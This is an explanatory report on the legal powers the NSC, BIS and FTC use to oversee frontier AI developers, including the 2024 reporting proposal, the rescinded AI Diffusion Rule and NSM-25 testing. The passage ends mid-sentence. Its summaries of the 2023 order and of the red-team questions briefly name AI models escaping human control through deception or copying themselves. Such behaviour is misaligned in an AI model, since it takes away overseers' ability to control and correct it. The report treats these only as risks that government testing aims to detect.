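# How the U.S. National Security Council, Bureau of Industry and Security and Federal Trade Commission Oversee Frontier AI

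## What the three bodies are and what each can compel

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The United States has no single regulator for these models. Three older federal bodies, none of them created to regulate AI, do much of the oversight, alongside several newer offices. The National Security Council (NSC) coordinates national security policy for the President. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. Congress created the FTC in 1914 and the NSC in 1947, and BIS gets most of its current power from a 2018 statute.

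From 2023 onward, officials applied these bodies' powers to AI developers, sometimes in new ways. Whether a particular use was lawful or likely to work depends on what that body can compel.

Oversight of an AI model can mean any of four tasks. The government may want information, such as what a company is training or what went wrong in an incident. It may want to test the model, for example for skill at breaking into computer networks. It may want to restrict the model's release or limit who has access to it. After harm occurs, it may want a remedy, either money for the people hurt or an order to stop. A body may have great power over one of these tasks and none over another. BIS, for example, can cut off a company's foreign customers but cannot compensate anyone.

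### The National Security Council

Congress established the NSC in the National Security Act of 1947. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council*, the purpose was to integrate domestic, foreign and military policy and to make the armed services and civilian departments cooperate. By statute, its members are the President, the Vice President and the Secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury. Other officials attend at the President's request. In everyday use, "the NSC" also means the White House staff who serve the council under the National Security Advisor, a presidential assistant whom the Senate does not confirm.

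Most of the work happens in committees, which each President organizes by memorandum. Groups of officials from the departments draft options and try to settle their differences. Unresolved issues go to the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, and then to the Principals Committee of cabinet secretaries, which the National Security Advisor normally chairs. The hardest questions go to the President.

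The council has little statutory power. Under *50 U.S.C. § 3021 National Security Council* (2023), its function is to "advise the President". Departments still treat decisions from the council's process as binding, because the President has approved them and directs the executive branch. NSC staff can therefore pass on an instruction to Commerce to prepare a rule, or to Energy to make a laboratory available.

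A private company is outside that chain of command. To compel one, the President needs a statute that gives him the power and a department to apply it. Under export control law, for example, Congress gave the President power over exports, and the Secretary of Commerce exercises it on his behalf. An NSC decision about an AI developer therefore reaches the company either as another agency's order or as a request it may decline.

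The NSC's practical influence depends on how well its staff can coordinate departments, and that staff has shrunk. In May 2025 President Trump and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had become acting National Security Advisor a few weeks earlier, began a large restructuring. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) put the staff at 350 and the target at about half that, with many of the NSC's powers moving to the State and Defense departments. An unnamed source in Central Florida Public Media's *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup* (2025) expected the staff to end up about the size it was at the end of Trump's first term. Most staff members are policy experts on loan from the departments and intelligence agencies.

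An analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication, gives a much lower number of fewer than 50 policy experts by June 2025, a level last seen under President Eisenhower. The counts are hard to compare because Axios counted the whole staff and Lawfare counted only the policy experts. The White House later began hiring again, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size* (Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak, 2025), so neither number is a reliable count for late 2026.

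Rubio still held both posts in June 2026, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. CBS News' *Trump's National Security Council trimmed in restructuring, sources say* identified his deputies as Robert Gabriel, until then a White House deputy chief of staff, and Andy Baker, the national security adviser to Vice President JD Vance.

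Lawfare reports that cabinet members continue to meet but the regular coordination beneath them has lapsed. The American Foreign Service Association (2026), which represents diplomats, makes the same complaint. Its examples from early 2026 include the closure of the airspace over El Paso after the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon deployed anti-drone equipment without coordinating. Diplomats have an interest in a strong interagency process, and it is hard to prove that a larger NSC staff would have prevented any one mishap. However, Horizon's more neutral guide supports a similar conclusion about AI. Reporting suggests that the NSC's cyber staff were not central to drafting the June 2026 executive order on AI, and the order assigns the NSC no role.

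### The Bureau of Industry and Security

BIS, unlike the NSC, can bind companies directly. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), Congress directed the President to control exports of commodities, software and technology where national security or foreign policy requires it. BIS sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It keeps a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten the United States. It can require a license, attach conditions to it, and suspend or revoke it.

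An item may need a license because of what it is, where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it. For instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy*, part of the EAR, bars exporters from supplying nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons projects without authorization. ECRA also covers some activities of Americans anywhere in the world, even when no controlled item changes hands. Congress widened that part of the law in 2022 to cover work relating to foreign military, security or intelligence services, as the United States Code's *Authority of the President* records.

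The United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) defines "export" to include sending an item out of the country "in any manner", so a file transfer counts. The definition also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, because the rules treat it as an export to that person's country. If a Chinese citizen on a work visa reads controlled design files in a California office, the employer has made an export to China. Permanent residents, refugees and certain others whom the law protects do not count as foreign persons.

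This definition covers sending an AI model abroad more clearly than it covers letting people abroad use one. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds, and whoever holds them can run a copy. Sending a file of weights abroad is a transmission in the ordinary sense. A customer in Toronto who types questions into a model on a server in Virginia gets answers but never holds the weights, and the statutory definition does not mention that kind of use. But Congress wrote that "export" *includes* the acts it listed, so it can be argued that other acts count too. Later disputes over models, and over remote access to chips, are about whether the definition extends beyond the listed acts.

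#### How BIS and the other departments decide on a license

An exporter who needs a license applies to BIS, which is not allowed to charge a fee. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications of a given kind. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under "case-by-case review", BIS does not start from that presumption. A change of review policy can determine whether a whole trade goes ahead, even if the list of controlled items stays the same. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain semiconductors bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

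The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may each review any export license application submitted to BIS and recommend approval or denial. President Clinton set this procedure in Executive Order 12981 (*Administration of Export Controls*, Federal Register, 1995), and later presidents have kept it with amendments. Commerce has nine days to check an application and refer it to the reviewing departments, which then have 30 days to make their recommendations. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite its legal basis, and one that fails to answer in time is treated as having no objection.

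If the departments disagree, the dispute climbs through up to four stages:

1. The Operating Committee, a body of officials from the departments, considers the case. Its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, decides within 14 days.
2. A department that disagrees has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries decide by majority vote within 11 days.
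3. A department that loses the vote has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board. The head of the department has to sign the letter. The Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote within 11 days.
4. A department that loses there has five days to write to the President.

With the first 39 days, these periods total 90 days, the order's limit for settling an application or sending it to the President. Cases can take longer because the limit excludes time spent on steps such as checks on the foreign recipient and requests for assurances from its government.

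Commerce has an advantage in this arrangement because it chairs every committee and its appointee decides the first stage without a vote. Congress made an exception in ECRA that allows the Operating Committee to decide by majority when the dispute concerns emerging or foundational technology. The NSC has no seat at any stage, but it can influence a case informally, or at the end if the case reaches the President.

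Applicants see little of this closed-door process, and the order gives them no right to challenge the outcome in court. A former chair of the Operating Committee, writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, concedes that the lack of insight into the process can be frustrating.

#### The is-informed letter

Executive Order 12981 applies to license applications but not to the earlier decision to require a license. BIS usually makes that decision by publishing a rule, but it can also notify a single company, through a private "is-informed" letter, that specified transactions now require a license. The company then breaks the law if it carries out those transactions without a license.

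BIS usually sends such letters to act quickly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes BIS using them fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment going to China, often for particular customers and often before issuing a public rule. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that BIS is using the letters more and more, and sent them to the chipmaker Nvidia as recently as 2025. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, apparently with such a letter.

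The legal basis is less clear than the practice. Just Security links the power to activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. This matches one provision of ECRA, under which Commerce may notify Americans individually that they need a license to support weapons projects. A broader provision, not limited to weapons, directs Commerce to maintain processes to inform persons, "either individually by specific notice" or by regulation, that they need a license to export. The United States Code's *Additional authorities* shows that provision still in force in February 2026. One can read it either as a free-standing power to impose new requirements by letter or as a rule about how to give notice of requirements that rest on another part of the Act. A third provision supports the broader practice, at least for emerging and foundational technologies, since it expressly allows interim controls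 "such as by informing a person that a license is required". But it applies to technologies that the government has first identified through an interagency process with public comment.

Two features of ECRA make such a letter hard to contest. Congress exempted most export control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act. BIS therefore does not have to give advance notice or invite comment, and a company cannot use the usual route to ask a court to review the agency's decision. Congress also made license and enforcement information confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing it is in the national interest. Outsiders may never see the letter, though congressional committees with jurisdiction can obtain the information on request.

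#### Penalties and limits

Anyone who willfully breaks the rules can be fined up to $1 million, and individuals can also be imprisoned for up to 20 years. Civil penalties can reach $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Commerce can also bar violators from exporting controlled items, which may be the worst penalty for a technology company. Officials can issue subpoenas, inspect records and search shipments to find violations.

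Of the four tasks, BIS is strongest at restricting access, and it can get information to support that. ECRA covers exports and certain activities that help foreign weapons programs and security services, but it gives BIS no general power over what an American company offers to American customers. An export restriction may effectively shut down a product for everyone if the company cannot tell its foreign users from its American ones, but that result comes from the company's systems, not from a power Congress granted.

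Congress also required the government to use export controls only to the extent necessary and after full consideration of the effect on the economy. The government may not use ECRA to control what the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects from regulation, including publications and other informational materials.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC oversees how companies treat the public within the United States. Congress designed the commission to be independent of the President. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Because these prohibitions are not specific to any industry, the FTC can apply them to an AI developer without new legislation. Most of the FTC's authority does not cover banks, common carriers, or organizations that do not operate for their own profit or that of their members.

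Deception and unfairness are separate tests, which the Federal Trade Commission (2025) sets out in an overview of its authority. A practice is deceptive if

- there is a representation, omission or practice,
- it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, and
- it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

If a developer falsely advertises that outside experts have tested its model for dangerous behavior, and customers relied on that claim in choosing the product, the FTC has a straightforward case. It need not show that the model did any damage. If a developer promises nothing about safety, the FTC has little basis for a case under this test, unless the developer's silence is itself misleading.

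Unfairness does not depend on what the company said. A practice is unfair if

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers,
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The word "likely" allows the FTC to act on an AI risk before the injury happens. The third element is harder to satisfy, because a general-purpose model that helps millions of people write and program brings large benefits, and the company will ask the FTC to weigh these against a harm that may be rare or uncertain. The injury must also fall on consumers, which is easier to show for the theft of a chatbot user's data than for an attack on a company that never bought the product.

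#### Getting information

The FTC's main tool in a consumer protection investigation is the civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena. The FTC can use it to require documents, physical objects, testimony and written answers to questions. A recipient who objects may petition the commission to narrow or withdraw the demand, and the full commission decides. If the recipient still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. Investigations are normally confidential, though the FTC may confirm one that the company has already disclosed in a press release or a public filing.

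The FTC can use a 6(b) order, named after a section of the FTC Act, to make companies answer questions about their business and practices for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of wrongdoing. It can then publish parts of what it learns, and it cites as an example a 2016 report on companies that buy patents to enforce them. A company that ignores the order faces a daily penalty starting 30 days after a notice of default. The 6(b) order is the three bodies' best legal tool for finding out how a whole industry behaves, because BIS can demand only the information it needs to run export controls and the NSC cannot demand any.

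#### Orders, penalties and the *AMG* decision

The FTC may issue a complaint when it has reason to believe that a company has broken the law. Many companies settle through a consent order, in which they accept binding terms without admitting liability and give up their right to go to court. The FTC takes public comments for 30 days before it makes the order final. A company that fights the complaint goes before an administrative law judge, then the commission itself, then a federal court of appeals.

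A first violation of Section 5 usually carries no fine. The Federal Trade Commission says it can seek civil penalties "in some instances", mainly when a company has violated an order that already binds it, has knowingly broken an FTC rule that defines the practice as unfair or deceptive, or knew that the FTC had condemned the same practice in an earlier litigated case. Some other statutes carry their own penalties. Often, none of these applies to a developer that misleads customers about a novel AI product. The FTC can order the developer to stop, and the order then deters further violations because each one carries a penalty.

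The FTC could fill the gap with a rule on AI practices, but Congress has made such rules slow to write. The commission must have reason to believe that the practice it wants to regulate is prevalent, and it must offer hearings at which interested parties have some right to cross-examine. A practice limited to one or two frontier developers may not count as prevalent.

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC go directly to a federal court for an injunction. For decades the commission also used these suits to make up for the lack of fines, by obtaining refunds for consumers and making companies surrender profits. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorize such monetary awards. The FTC can still seek injunctions, including against a company that is about to break the law.

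The FTC now relies mainly on Section 19 of the FTC Act to recover money for consumers. If a company has broken an FTC rule, the commission can sue at once. Otherwise it must first complete an administrative case and any appeals, then prove in a second suit that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that released a model carelessly but believed its own assurances might therefore never owe its customers anything.

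### Who tests the models

None of the three bodies tests AI models, and none of the statutes above requires developers to submit them for testing. BIS could perhaps make testing a condition of an export license, and a company could agree to outside assessments in an FTC consent order, but the first requires a license application and the second a suspected violation. This report therefore often refers to three other offices, whose roles are described in Horizon's guide. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The National Security Agency, the military's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, has technical staff who can judge a model's hacking ability, and under the June 2026 order its director decides which models count as "covered frontier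 models". The National Cyber Director runs a White House office of a few dozen people that reportedly led much of the drafting of that order.

| Body | Legal source | Strongest power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | National Security Act of 1947 | Coordinates departments and passes on the President's decisions to them | Cannot order a company to do anything |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Export Control Reform Act of 2018; Export Administration Regulations | Can require a license for foreign access, by public rule or private letter | No general power over sales to Americans |
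| Federal Trade Commission | FTC Act, chiefly Sections 5 and 6(b) | Can compel documents, testimony and written answers | Usually no fine for a first violation; refunds are slow and hard to win |

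## The 2023 to 2025 rules on training reports and model weights

Before 2023, BIS affected AI developers mainly through its controls on chips. It could keep a Chinese company from buying the processors needed to train a large model, but it had no rule aimed at the models. Under the Biden administration, BIS proposed in September 2024 that developers report their largest training runs to the government, and in January 2025 it issued a rule that required a license to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad. The reporting proposal appears never to have become a final rule, and BIS never enforced the weights rule.

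Both rules used the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training to determine whether it was powerful enough to regulate. The threshold was 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros.

### The reporting proposal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. The order defined these models as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software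 flaws, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a single mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule published in the Federal Register that September, would have replaced the survey with a permanent reporting duty. The proposal covered U.S. citizens, permanent residents, U.S. companies and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centers counted as companies.

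Either of two activities would trigger a report:

- a training run that used more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training

A cluster running at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same run would take about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covered facilities that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month.

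BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold. The order also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. BIS planned to cover those models in a separate survey.

#### The schedule and the questions

Companies would notify BIS by email four times a year, on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each notice would have to cover the next six months. A developer planning to start a large training run in September, for example, would have to report it by April 15. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a complete one. A developer with no more activities to report would have to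 confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

The questions had to address four topics, although BIS could add others:

- training under way or planned, and the physical and cyber protections around it
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior, and what the company had done in response
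- anything else that bore on a model's safety and reliability or on national security

BIS particularly wanted red-team results on whether a model made it easier to develop biological weapons, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, could influence real or virtual events through software, or could copy itself.

The rule would have given the government early warning and access to test results that companies usually keep private. But BIS could not have used it to delay a training run or block a release, even if the answers were alarming. The rule also did not require companies to run any tests, so a developer that tested little would have had little to disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, wanted BIS to go further for a similar reason. Its public comment, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), asked for fuller quarterly reports that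 gave a more valid picture of companies' red-teaming, a confidential channel for their workers to report concerns, and a registry of large collections of chips.

The public would probably not have seen the reports, because the Defense Production Act forbids publishing such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

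BIS could not use its export powers for this proposal, because a company that trains a model in Iowa and keeps it there is not exporting anything. The order relied instead on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President take steps to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. Presidents had delegated the Act's power to gather information to Commerce, and Commerce had delegated it to BIS, long before anyone applied it to AI.

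Under that broad power, the President may require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administer the Act. Congress added that this includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, which in the Act covers homeland security as well as military production. BIS also has a long practice of surveying private industries at the request of the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies.

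Opponents of the order argued that Biden was stretching a defense supply law to cover AI safety. The objection has some support in the statute, because the government may collect information only to enforce or administer the Act, and a company that sells a chatbot to the public might supply nothing to the military. The proposed duty also looked different from an ordinary industry study, which ends when the agency has its answers. Companies would have had to report every quarter while they stayed above the thresholds.

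BIS answered by tying each topic to defense procurement. It said that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know who was building such models, whether they were reliable enough for military use and whether an enemy could disable or steal them. BIS said the government also had to know what dangerous things the models could do, to decide whether to invest in defenses. It described the repeated reports as an "ongoing assessment" of a fast-changing industry.

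The argument is stronger for a count of developers and clusters, which is close to what BIS asks of shipbuilders or chipmakers, and for a question about the security of a model the Pentagon might buy, which is fairly close. It is weaker for a test of whether a commercial model can copy itself. BIS reasoned that an adversary might misuse the model and the country might need to prepare, but the same reasoning would justify safety reports from almost any industry whose products could be turned into weapons. A court might still have accepted that reasoning, given how much the Act leaves to the President's discretion, though BIS never finalized the proposal, so developers had no final rule to challenge.

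Public comments closed on October 11, 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the measure as unfinished in a copy from mid-November (AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024)). President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule afterward. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act or the 2012 order that delegates its powers. BIS therefore lost the instruction to collect the reports but probably kept whatever legal power it had to do so. A later president could reissue the instruction but would face the same dispute about the Act.

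### The license requirement for model weights

One week before Trump took office, BIS issued a second and much larger measure, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS based it on ECRA, so it survived the revocation of Biden's order. It took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), it would have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights.

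BIS chose to regulate the weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Developers often publish the basic design of their models, and a competitor can work out much of the rest. Developers can produce the weights only by training a model for months on thousands of advanced chips. Someone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards that stop a public chatbot from helping users make a nerve agent, for example.

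The EAR's list of controlled items gives each kind of item a classification number. BIS created a new number, 4E091, for the parameters of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations. All training counted toward that total, including later fine-tuning, but collecting and cleaning the data did not.

#### Which models crossed the line

A common rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate the number of operations before training begins:

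operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterward takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to six operations per parameter per token.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25, operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold. With 40 trillion tokens, the same model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations and falls under 4E091. It crosses the threshold at about 33 trillion tokens. A developer who trained on 30 trillion tokens and then used another 1.5 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning would also cross it, at 1.05 × 10^26.

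BIS made two exceptions based on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. First, 4E091 did not cover published weights. It also did not cover the weights of a published model that someone had trained further, as long as the extra training did not exceed 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the threshold set by the second exception, whichever was higher.

The second exception applied to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. BIS did not control a closed model if training it took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. The reasoning was that nobody would steal a model when a better one was free. For example, if a developer anywhere released an open-weight model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, every closed model trained with fewer operations would drop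 out of 4E091, and the fine-tuning limit would rise to 7.5 × 10^25. The AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to determine the threshold as it changed. The Institute, now CAISI, would therefore have had a direct part in deciding which exports needed a license, though exporters could also classify their own models.

#### Who could receive the weights

The license requirement applied to every country, but BIS relaxed it for 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of these places could receive weights without a license if they met specified security standards. They could also store the weights in other countries, except Macau and those in Country Group D:5, the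 EAR's list of countries under a U.S. arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For most other recipients, BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

An American developer could thus put its weights in its own secure data center in India, but would probably not get permission to give them to an Indian company. The Indian company could still use the model over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on that kind of access. BIS also exempted deemed exports to people who worked for companies from the United States or the 18 places, so this control did not require a license for a Chinese engineer at a California AI laboratory to keep working with the weights.

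#### Models trained abroad

BIS claimed authority over some models that no American had made. Foreign direct product rules have long allowed it to control certain foreign products made directly with American technology. BIS wrote a new rule of this kind for model weights that treated a data center as a kind of factory and the chips as its major components. If those chips were subject to the EAR, so were any 4E091 weights they produced.

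If a French company trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in Norway, the weights would fall under American export law even though the company, the data center and the engineers were all European. The company could send the weights to a Japanese partner that met the security standards. To send them to a partner in Brazil, it would need a license, which BIS would probably refuse. It would not need a license if it published the weights openly.

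The new classification also affected American cloud companies. A foreign customer that rents chips in Virginia to train a model will normally want to transfer the weights to its own country, which is an export. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) explains that the rule presumed certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorized export of 4E091 weights, which in effect restricted what American providers could offer customers in China.

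#### The limits on chips

Control over weights would have achieved little if other countries could train equivalent models themselves, so most of the AI Diffusion Rule dealt with chips. BIS extended its license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and limited how much computing power most countries could acquire. It measured computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is calculated for each chip and then added up. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by TechCrunch that 12 million TPP equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The last column of the table uses that rate.

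| Limit for countries outside the 18 allies and D:5 | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One recipient's small orders in a year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licensed sales to one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,000 |
| One approved data center company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved data center company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 317,000 |

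BIS set the limits for approved companies about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought necessary to train the most advanced models. A government could also double its country's allocation by giving assurances about protecting the chips. The 18 allies faced few such limits, but large cloud companies seeking a single approval for data centers around the world had to accept limits on where they put their capacity. An American company with that approval could place no more than half of its computing power outside the United States, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the allied group.

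### Objections to the threshold and the license requirement

#### Compute as a measure of danger

Critics of compute thresholds object that the number of training operations is a poor measure of what a model can do. BIS argued that more computation generally gives better performance "given a fixed model architecture", but developers keep changing their architectures. Many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token. A model that has 500 billion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token needs about a tenth of the computation in the example above, so it could train on 40 trillion tokens and stay far below the threshold. Developers also improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to work on each answer, and neither adds to the training total.

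As training methods improve, models below a fixed threshold become more capable, and as chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models exceed it. The order's separate 10^23 threshold for biological models was an early response that reflected this problem. It was based on the assumption that a specialized model could be dangerous after a thousandth of the computation.

Compute has an advantage over any capability test because companies set a budget of operations before they start training, while nobody can test a model for dangerous skills until it exists. Compute can also be checked, and a threshold based on it spares small companies and most universities from reporting. BIS promised to consider better measures as they became available, and Biden's order required Commerce to update the reporting thresholds over time.

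The compute threshold is a rough proxy for risk, so it is easier to defend as a reason to require reports than as a reason to refuse a license. Under the reporting proposal, the developer of a harmless model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to file some paperwork, and BIS estimated the total burden on all companies at 5,000 hours a year. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, license applications to export the same model's weights would have faced a presumption of denial for most of the world.

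#### The exemption for open weights

BIS exempted open models, so an adversary had no need to steal a closed model if an open one was good enough. A developer could also publish its weights to the entire world without a license, but needed one to give them to a single vetted company in Poland. Because the threshold moved with the best open model, a Chinese developer could loosen American controls by publishing a strong model.

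BIS made this choice because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Independent researchers use open models to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies build products such as translation software on them. NTIA, another agency in the Commerce Department, had recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor open models and keep the option of restricting future ones.

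These reasons support the exemption as it stood in January 2025. They would have weakened if open models had caught up with closed ones, because 4E091 would then have covered almost nothing. BIS accepted that lack of coverage for models behind the frontier, where it considered controls useless. The rule included no way to deal with a dangerous open model, and BIS committed only to continued monitoring.

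#### The burden on allies

The list of 18 left out many friendly countries. Mondaq names Iceland and Israel, along with much of the European Union and Eastern Europe. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were listed, so companies in France would have faced different rules from companies in Portugal, even though both countries belong to the same single market.

BIS argued for a worldwide license requirement because exported goods and files can be sent on to other countries. Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and weights are far easier to move than chips. If BIS required a license only for risky countries, a buyer in a safe country could obtain the file and forward it to a risky one. This argument justifies some control over every destination, and BIS admitted that even an ally with good export laws carried some risk. The argument is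 weaker support for a presumption of denial for a NATO member such as Poland, since BIS could have reviewed such applications case by case and attached security conditions.

According to Mondaq, several prominent American AI and technology companies publicly complained that the rule held back American business without solving the security problem, while other American AI companies supported it.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

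On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who ran BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime. The Commerce Department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new regulation, as quoted in Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The administration also claimed that the rule would have damaged relations with other countries.

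BIS had not yet repealed the rule, although some news reports treated the announcement as its end. Classification 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, even though BIS had said it would not enforce it. Exporters could reasonably act as if it were gone, but they were less secure than they would have been after a repeal, because officials can withdraw an instruction not to enforce a rule more easily than they can write a new rule.

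The older controls on chips remained in force. On the day of the announcement, BIS also published guidance on some of the same risks. It warned that supplying chips or computing services to train a model for a company based in China or another embargoed country could be a sign of a prohibited use, such as work on weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence. The warning depended on the customer and the model's purpose, regardless of how many operations the training used.

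The guidance did not fully replace the rule's restrictions on cloud services. Mondaq concluded in 2025 that, without the rule, no American export control would stop a company from using lawfully acquired chips to train AI for customers in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centers in countries near China later supplied those customers with computing power, although BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of this.

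BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in an interim final rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives November 15 as the date of issue, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives November 16 as the release date, with publication and legal effect scheduled for November 19. According to The Vanguard USA, BIS notes in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced".

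The items National Law Review lists under the new data center control are advanced chips, equipment containing them, and associated software and technology. Model weights are not on the list, and the repeal removes the only classification BIS had written for them. BIS can now control weights only through its general power over particular recipients and uses, and through is-informed letters.

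## The 2024 and 2026 presidential memoranda on AI in national security

BIS aimed the reporting proposal and the AI Diffusion Rule at companies, while two presidents issued memoranda telling federal agencies how to test, buy and use AI for national security. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on October 24, 2024. President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. Each memorandum assigns tasks to specific officials, sets deadlines and names who receives the results. Comparing the two shows what the NSC coordinates and how much of that work concerns AI companies.

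### Testing under the 2024 memorandum

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden made the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. The Institute would lead unclassified tests of whether a model could help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, and of what it might do without human direction. It had 180 days to pursue testing of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". If any agency found that a model could be used to harm public safety significantly, the Institute would tell the developer and pass on any recommendations, which the developer could ignore.

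Some tests require secret information. An examiner cannot tell whether a model's advice on bomb design is accurate without knowing the correct answer, which is classified. Biden gave this work to agencies with the relevant expertise:

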